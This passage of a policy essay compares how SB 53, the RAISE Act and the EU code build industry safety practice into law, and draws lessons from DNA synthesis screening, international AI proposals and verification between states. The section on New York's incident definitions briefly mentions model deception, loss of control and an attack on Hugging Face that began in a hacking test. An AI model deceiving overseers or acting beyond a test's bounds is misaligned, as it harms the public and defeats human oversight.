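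Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance. The attorney general has to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. The first public accusation came from a watchdog group, which alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

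Some of this weakness was deliberate. SB 53 is a reduced version of SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Drafts of SB 53 would have let the attorney general write rules on definitions such as who counts as a frontier developer. In the final version, the state's Department of Technology only advises the legislature on changes, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025). Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and it must consider "widely accepted national and international standards" when making them, which gives standards bodies another way to influence the law. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the loss of safety and liability provisions to technology industry lobbying.

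In their report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer and colleagues defend the law mainly because it should produce evidence. Regulating AI early may lock in bad rules, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. On this view, the weakness of the first frameworks matters less if officials learn from them.

That defence depends on how the state carries out the law. Singer and colleagues think the most important early choices include which companies to cover, how much detail to demand in a framework, and how to sort urgent incident reports from trivial ones. They also want California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. These are largely recommendations for making the law work, and after less than a year in force there was little enforcement to judge. Since the report came out, one of its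 writers has taken a job at the state office that receives developers' reports, another has gone to Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text closely follows California's law, including the clause on industry-consensus best practices. In the findings of the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the legislature openly credits the major developers with establishing safety frameworks "as an industry best practice", but adds that not all developers provide consistent and sufficient information.

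New York's act addresses weaknesses in California's version. A developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, so a vague framework is easier to challenge. The act also creates an office, funded by the large developers, within the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules. If frameworks contain too little detail, the office can consider requiring more information without waiting for a new law.

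| | EU code and AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a safety framework must contain | Risk management measures that the code specifies | The developer's approach to ten listed subjects | The same subjects, "in detail" |
| Role of industry practice | Signatories promise a "state-of-the-art" framework | Developers describe how they incorporate consensus best practices | Same as California |
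| Who can add detail | AI Office, by revising the code | The legislature | A state office, by making rules |
| Largest penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the New York office within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. However, the definition of such an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts if it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and did not take place in a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and began in a test of hacking ability, so a developer could argue that a similar incident need not be reported. Definitions like this deserve close reading when a law starts from companies'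 own practice, because they determine how much the government learns about what happens inside a laboratory.

Neither state's law requires a framework to be good enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* makes the same criticism of every American law and proposal it reviewed in 2026.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order for laboratories worldwide. Most orders are for harmless research, but a few could help someone make a dangerous pathogen or toxin. The industry started checking for these orders before any government told it to, and its history illustrates what can happen when officials approve of a voluntary rule but don't require it.

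Concern about the misuse of synthetic DNA became serious in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that private groups developed screening software in the mid-2000s, which companies could choose to use. The US government had guidelines for researchers who worked with modified DNA, but none for the companies that sold it. In 2009 leading firms formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and agreed on a common protocol, which they updated in 2017. Under the protocol, members check what a customer has ordered and who the customer is, keep records, and follow guidelines on when to alert the authorities (The Scientist, *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*).

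Governments then took up much the same approach. The US Department of Health and Human Services issued its first guidance for suppliers in 2010. Britain published guidance for suppliers and their customers in October 2024, and ISO issued a standard on synthetic DNA that year, as listed in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The companies' early work helped because officials could see that screening was practical and that firms could stay in business while doing it.

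But guidance is optional. By 2026 no country had passed a law requiring suppliers to screen orders or check their customers, according to *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening*. The United States came closest in 2024 with a framework requiring federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that declared they followed the screening rules. An executive order paused it in May 2025, and the government did not issue a replacement.

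California has kept a smaller version of the same idea. Its public universities maintain an online list of suppliers that meet the consortium's criteria, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key Policies*. Following a private protocol has become almost a requirement for selling to those universities. But a purchasing rule can only influence suppliers that want to sell to the buyer, and a company that serves private customers abroad can ignore it.

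Suppliers outside the consortium weaken a screening rule more than non-members weaken most voluntary programmes. If chemical companies responsible for 80% of an industry's pollution halve their emissions, total pollution falls by 40% even if the others change nothing. Screening does not bring a proportional benefit, because a customer refused by nine suppliers can still buy from a tenth that does not check. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) also warns that voluntary screening leaves openings for malicious buyers. Non-members that skip screening can charge less and deliver sooner, because they do not need trained staff to investigate each suspicious order.

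Responsible suppliers therefore have good reason to want a law. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that Congress should require the screening these firms already do, so that companies unwilling to screen lose access to the American market. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would direct the Commerce Department to require screening of orders and customers, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. In June, scientists, security experts and former White House officials signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping (GEN, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026).

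A law that only copied the protocol would still be incomplete. One of the letter's signatories argues in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* (The Scientist) that a regulation without audits or consequences is just another voluntary guideline. The 2024 framework had this flaw because it relied on suppliers' own declarations, and SB 53 has it to a lesser degree.

### Does industry write the weakest acceptable rule?

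The usual argument for writing industry norms into law is that companies know more than officials and move faster. The claim that they know more is well supported. DNA suppliers had a workable protocol before the US government issued any guidance for them, and AI developers were writing safety frameworks before any law mentioned such frameworks.

The evidence on speed is mixed. Europe's AI standards process took more than three years to produce a single text on quality management, largely because a very large committee had to agree. The code of practice took less than a year. Its drafters consulted just as widely, but a small group of independent experts decided what went into each version. California's method is quicker still, because the duty to describe best practices covers new practices as the industry adopts them, without amendment. However, nobody is responsible for deciding what the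 consensus is or whether it is any good.

Consensus also tends to favour the least careful participant. If every member has to agree that a practice is common, one company that finds it expensive can keep it off the list. The gap between what all developers accept and what some already do appears to be large, since even the best of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded fell well short of the companies' best practices combined. A law based on the best practices in the industry would require far more than one based on what every company does, but each requirement would already be in at least one company's framework.

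The EU code does this in part. Its signatories promise a "state-of-the-art" framework, and METR (2025), comparing the code with SB 53, reads this as a commitment to meet and exceed best practice. When one developer finds a better way to test for dangerous abilities, the AI Office can ask the others why they have not adopted it. A drawback is that a company may hesitate to publicise an improvement that will raise the requirements for everyone, including itself. Firms also cannot be sure in advance what will satisfy the regulator, and this uncertainty would affect smaller developers most.

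A legal reward for following a standard can also turn the standard's minimum into the normal level of care. Once a company has done enough to earn the presumption of conformity or a defence in court, any extra care costs money and brings no additional legal protection. Legislators can limit this by making the protection temporary, or by withholding it from a company that knew of a danger the standard did not cover.

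Governments can also keep the most important choice, setting the standards, for themselves. In November 2026 California's Government Operations Agency, advised by four outside experts, recommended that the state, not companies, set baseline safety standards for all AI developers. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the agency also wants compulsory independent testing during training, development and deployment, and the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Newsom criticised Washington for "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse".

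Most experts in testing models would still work in or near the industry, so the state would need their help to write its baseline. But a company could no longer comply with the law just by accurately describing a weak practice. The proposals need new legislation, and the industry's lobbyists will have another chance to narrow it, as they did with SB 53.

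## Whether other countries accept rules made by AI companies

California can fine a developer that breaks its own safety framework, but it has no power over a laboratory in Shanghai that sells nothing in the state. Rules for frontier AI can cover every country where the models are built or used only if other governments accept them.

Shared industry practice could make agreement between states easier, even if industry bodies have no right to make rules on behalf of everyone AI affects. Governments have less to negotiate if developers in several countries already run the same tests. People who hope that industry bodies will support international rules often confuse making agreement easier with having the right to make the rules. Shipping treaties rely on technical rules from private classification societies, but that does not entitle the societies to decide how much oil pollution Spain should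 accept on its coast.

### Fair participation and good results

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguishes two reasons people accept rules. With "input legitimacy", they accept a rule because they, or representatives they chose, had a fair say in it. With "output legitimacy", they accept it because it produces good results. Most airline passengers, for example, had no say in the rules for maintaining engines, but they accept them because aircraft rarely crash.

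An industry body for frontier AI would have to win acceptance abroad mainly through its results. Three American companies are planning the Standards Authority, and most of the people its mistakes would harm live in other countries and have no vote in it. But good results are hard to demonstrate when the aim is to prevent rare disasters, since nobody can point to a biological attack that a safety test prevented. If the body also kept its findings secret, foreign governments would have almost nothing to judge it by.

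Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane set out a more detailed test in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They argue that an international institution can have a right to make rules without being as democratic as a national government. To have that right, it must respect basic rights, follow its own stated procedures and do better than any feasible alternative. Outsiders need enough reliable information to check this, and democratic states need to keep consenting to the arrangement. By this test, a private AI body might be acceptable for a few years because nothing better exists, then lose its right to make rules once governments could build something better.

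Participation also matters more for some decisions. People in Kenya or Brazil may be happy to let a company's engineers reduce false alarms in a test for biological risks, but not to let them decide how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable.

### What leaders and companies asked for in September 2026

Two proposals appeared on 21 September, as heads of government gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. One was a joint statement on frontier AI. The version on the Finnish president's website, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), lists leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the number had risen to 21 countries by the next day. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and Kazakhstan, but not the United States or China.

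The other proposal came from OpenAI. Two days later, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio spoke to the UN Security Council. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises their speeches.

| Who | Main requests | Role for companies |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission | Testing before release; common standards; shared reports of serious incidents; possibly an international institution | Write safety protocols and give independent evaluators enough access |
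| OpenAI's proposal | American-led technical standards, especially for AI that helps to build its successors | Help set standards through national industry bodies |
| Altman at the Security Council | Common standards for testing and oversight; fast incident reports; secure channels for warnings | Show strong evidence that a model will stay under human control |
| Amodei at the Security Council | Narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; ways for states to verify commitments | Follow common standards for testing |
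| Bengio at the Security Council | Licences for frontier AI; a common definition of an incident | Obtain a licence |
| Delangue at the Security Council | Stronger standards for disclosing incidents; more use of open-source AI | Share full records of what their AI agents did |

Almost everyone wanted common measurements and incident reports, which supports the claim that industry practice can make agreement easier. They disagreed about whether a government should be able to stop a release. OpenAI wrote that its standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements" (Constantin, *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, 2026). The 21 leaders asked companies for mandatory testing before release but did not specify who would enforce it. Bengio called for licensing (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026), which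 would give governments the most power.

The leaders' most ambitious idea was for UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and call states together when AI crossed a capability threshold. They gave companies no role in running it. They also wanted every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Without it, a member country might be unable to judge the evidence presented to it.

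OpenAI would develop the standards through CAISI and national industry bodies, building on the AI safety institutes in ten other countries, including Japan, India and Kenya. The standards could cover how much of a company's research is done by AI alone, which automated research needs immediate human review, and how to rank incidents by severity. Each government would decide whether to make them law, so OpenAI is not claiming a right to bind other countries. But whoever drafts the standards decides what governments can choose from, and a country with few specialists may find it easier to copy the text than to improve it.

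According to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026), Altman made a similar concession in New York, telling the Council that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions and that governments accountable to their people had to shape them. The next day, as Stan notes, The Information reported his company's plan for the Standards Authority, which no government would oversee. Although the companies had first wanted federal oversight, the plan gives foreign governments a reason to wait and see what the companies do. ABC News also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic released new models in the week after they first called for a slower pace.

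Altman said no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%, as Stanciuc reports in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026). Nobody can prove that a risk is zero, so someone has to decide how much evidence is enough. Shared tests would give every government the same information about a model, but governments could reasonably draw different conclusions from it.

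OpenAI's plan also relies on American leadership, and the American government did not want a global regulator. On 22 September, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that rapid progress in AI was no reason to pause (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). Voluntary technical standards may be the only kind of international cooperation this administration would support, which is a practical argument for OpenAI's approach. Allies that want binding rules would then have to seek them without American support.

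In November, the Dutch and Canadian governments published a joint declaration on AI safety. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of frontier AI alone. The declaration credits policymakers, researchers and AI companies with laying the groundwork for cooperation. This wording treats companies as necessary partners but gives them no authority over anyone else.

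### China's position

China wants governments to lead. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed. The founding members include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and several others signed later that month (Fudan University, 2026). By November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The organisation was still preparing to begin full operations.

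WAICO has a stronger claim to fair participation than any body of American companies, because its members are states and many are poorer countries that other AI initiatives have left out. At its launch, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern the technology (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). But a government can join without giving its citizens a say, and some of the members are not democracies. WAICO has not produced any results yet. China has emphasised practical partnerships and building skills in developing countries, neither of which would require inspections of Chinese laboratories.

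Governments do not divide neatly between the two paths that *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* contrasts, an open and inclusive one led by China and an American one centred on export controls. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan praised China's leadership at the launch of WAICO and two months later signed the joint statement with Germany and Canada. Joining both is sensible for a country without a frontier developer, because it gains a say in each and doesn't have to guess which will matter.

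At the Security Council, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for equal attention to development and security. Russia's representative argued that each state should decide how to keep AI under human control and that international dialogue should be between governments. An industry body could advise those governments on technical matters but would have no standing in the dialogue.

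Chinese developers have taken some part in joint safety commitments. Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which make some of China's strongest models, did not. In December 2024, DeepSeek and Alibaba were among 17 companies that signed other commitments through a Chinese industry alliance. No Chinese company belongs to the Frontier Model Forum or signed the White House accord of September 2026. Chinese and American companies have made similar promises, but mostly in separate groups, and neither group has a way to check on the other.

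### The case for starting with industry

The best argument for starting with industry is its expertise. Diplomats who draft a treaty without help from the few companies that have trained frontier models might set a threshold that is obsolete a year later.

Companies can also try out a method before a government commits to it. Suppose three developers agree on five levels of severity for incidents and use them for a year. They may find that two of the levels are impossible to tell apart, or that companies rank the same event differently. A treaty could then adopt a version that fixes these problems. Fixing them after ratification would require dozens of governments to agree again.

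A common testing method helps even governments that distrust each other. If an American and a Chinese developer both report how often a model helped novices with the same set of biological tasks, each government can understand the other country's figures, even if it doubts that they are honest. If only American companies used the method, it would give Washington an opening position in talks, but most of the negotiating would remain.

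### Why other countries might refuse

Allied governments may see a body funded and run by American companies as an extension of American power. In July, Altman proposed an American-led forum that would make AI available to countries and companies that took part and followed the rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Those conditions could strengthen this impression. Access to the best models is a strong incentive to join, but a country that accepts a rule because it fears losing access may not consider the rule legitimate, and may drop it as soon as another supplier offers a comparable model.

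Rival countries may see rules made by AI companies as a trade barrier. If American companies choose tests that suit their own products, a country that requires those tests will exclude foreign competitors without imposing a tariff. World Trade Organization rules offer some protection. Under them, members should generally base technical regulations on international standards, and in 2000 a WTO committee agreed on principles for writing such standards. One principle is that membership of an international standards organization should be open, without discrimination, to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members, so a group limited to three companies would not qualify. But these rules cover goods, so they are more likely to apply to a robot with an AI model inside it than to a chatbot sold over the internet.

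The public has had the least say. The Security Council's four invited speakers were three chief executives and a scientist. Only their governments represented teachers, patients and people whose jobs AI may replace. Delangue told the Council that the greatest danger was the imbalance between a few companies or countries and everyone else. That imbalance is real, although his company would benefit from the open models he recommends.

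OpenAI accepts much of this criticism. In its blueprint for a federal framework, it writes that representative government should decide how society manages frontier risks, "not... private companies acting alone". In another policy document, it acknowledges that frontier laboratories largely set their own rules today and says it wants to replace that system with publicly accountable standards and independent verification. If the leading developers do not claim a right to govern, governments can use the developers' standards as a draft and give them authority.

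Supporters of an industry-led start can answer the other objections by changing how the body works. It could open membership to developers from any country, including open-model companies. This would help answer the charge of protectionism, but a small laboratory in Nairobi might be unable to spare anyone to attend, so the body would have to pay some members' costs. It would also need to limit how many votes companies from one country could hold. If Chinese companies joined, it would have to keep sensitive test results out of meetings, since a list of effective ways to misuse a model is useful to any government.

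Non-industry funding would do more for independence. Under the division that Nguyen and colleagues proposed, companies would pay only for testing equipment. If writing and updating the standards cost $11 million a year, the 21 countries and the European Commission could cover it by paying $500,000 each. Governments that paid could demand seats, published drafts and a right of appeal. The result would be closer to a public institution with industry advisers, which would probably be easier for other countries to accept, but also slower and more exposed to diplomatic disputes.

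### What states would need to verify about one another

A government that accepts foreign safety rules still needs to know whether other countries are following them. After examining several possible agreements, experts at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that an agreement's political prospects can depend on whether each state can tell if the others are complying. A state that slows its own developers while a rival secretly continues could lose its lead and its security.

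*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent verification methods that states could eventually combine. It focuses on AI development and use that requires thousands of advanced chips. One method uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. If a state defeated one method, another might still catch it. But many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them, and Baker and colleagues warn that the methods need safeguards against abuse.

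Checking a declared training run could work by sampling, along lines that the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023. The developer saves regular snapshots of the model and a record of how it trained between them. Inspectors then pick some of these segments at random, rerun them on computers they trust, and see whether they get the same result. Suppose the developer has falsified 1% of the segments and the inspectors check 300. The chance of missing every false one is:

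0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

The inspectors would therefore have about a 95% chance of catching the developer without rerunning the whole training process. Companies could supply nearly everything needed for such a check. But the calculation applies only to computers that the inspectors know about. If the forbidden training takes place in an undeclared data centre, checking 3,000 segments instead of 300 at the declared one will not detect it.

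The International Atomic Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Before 1991, its inspectors in Iraq concentrated on the sites that Iraq had declared. After the Gulf War they discovered a large secret weapons programme, and in 1997 the agency adopted a protocol that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which represents the operators of nuclear power plants, can send engineers from rival countries into one another's plants partly because it looks at safety and leaves the search for weapons to governments.

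AI would need a similar division of work:

| What another state wants to know | What companies could supply | What requires a government |
|---|---|---|
| Did a developer test its model before release? | Test records and access for foreign evaluators | A law that compels unwilling developers |
| Did a known data centre train only what its owner declared? | Training records, monitoring devices on chips, interviews with staff | Permission for foreign inspectors to enter, and protection for whistleblowers |
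| Does a country have undeclared data centres? | Sales records from chip makers and builders | Customs data, satellite images and other intelligence |
| Is a military training a forbidden model? | Very little, since secrecy laws bind contractors | Consent to inspection, or intelligence gathering |
| Has a serious incident occurred? | A prompt report in an agreed format | A secure channel to other governments |

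The largest data centres are hard to hide. If each chip uses roughly one kilowatt, a cluster of 100,000 chips needs about 100 megawatts before cooling, and power lines and cooling equipment on that scale are visible in satellite images. But the images do not show what the chips are doing, and smaller or scattered clusters are easier to hide.

States will also trust a foreign company's evidence less if they think its government controls the company. Chinese law obliges organisations to support state intelligence work, so American officials would have reason to doubt a Chinese developer's records. Chinese officials could have similar doubts about American developers that work for the Pentagon. Inspectors from both countries, or from a third country that both trust, would have to examine the evidence themselves. An industry body could agree on a format for the evidence and train people to read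 it, but it could not order either country's military to let inspectors into a building.

That September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed a much simpler arrangement, a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways*. Curi expects industry recommendations to shape the American approach heavily. Companies could help by agreeing on which incidents are that serious and reporting them to their own governments within hours. Each government would still decide whether to notify the other, and neither could be sure that the other had reported an accident in a military laboratory.
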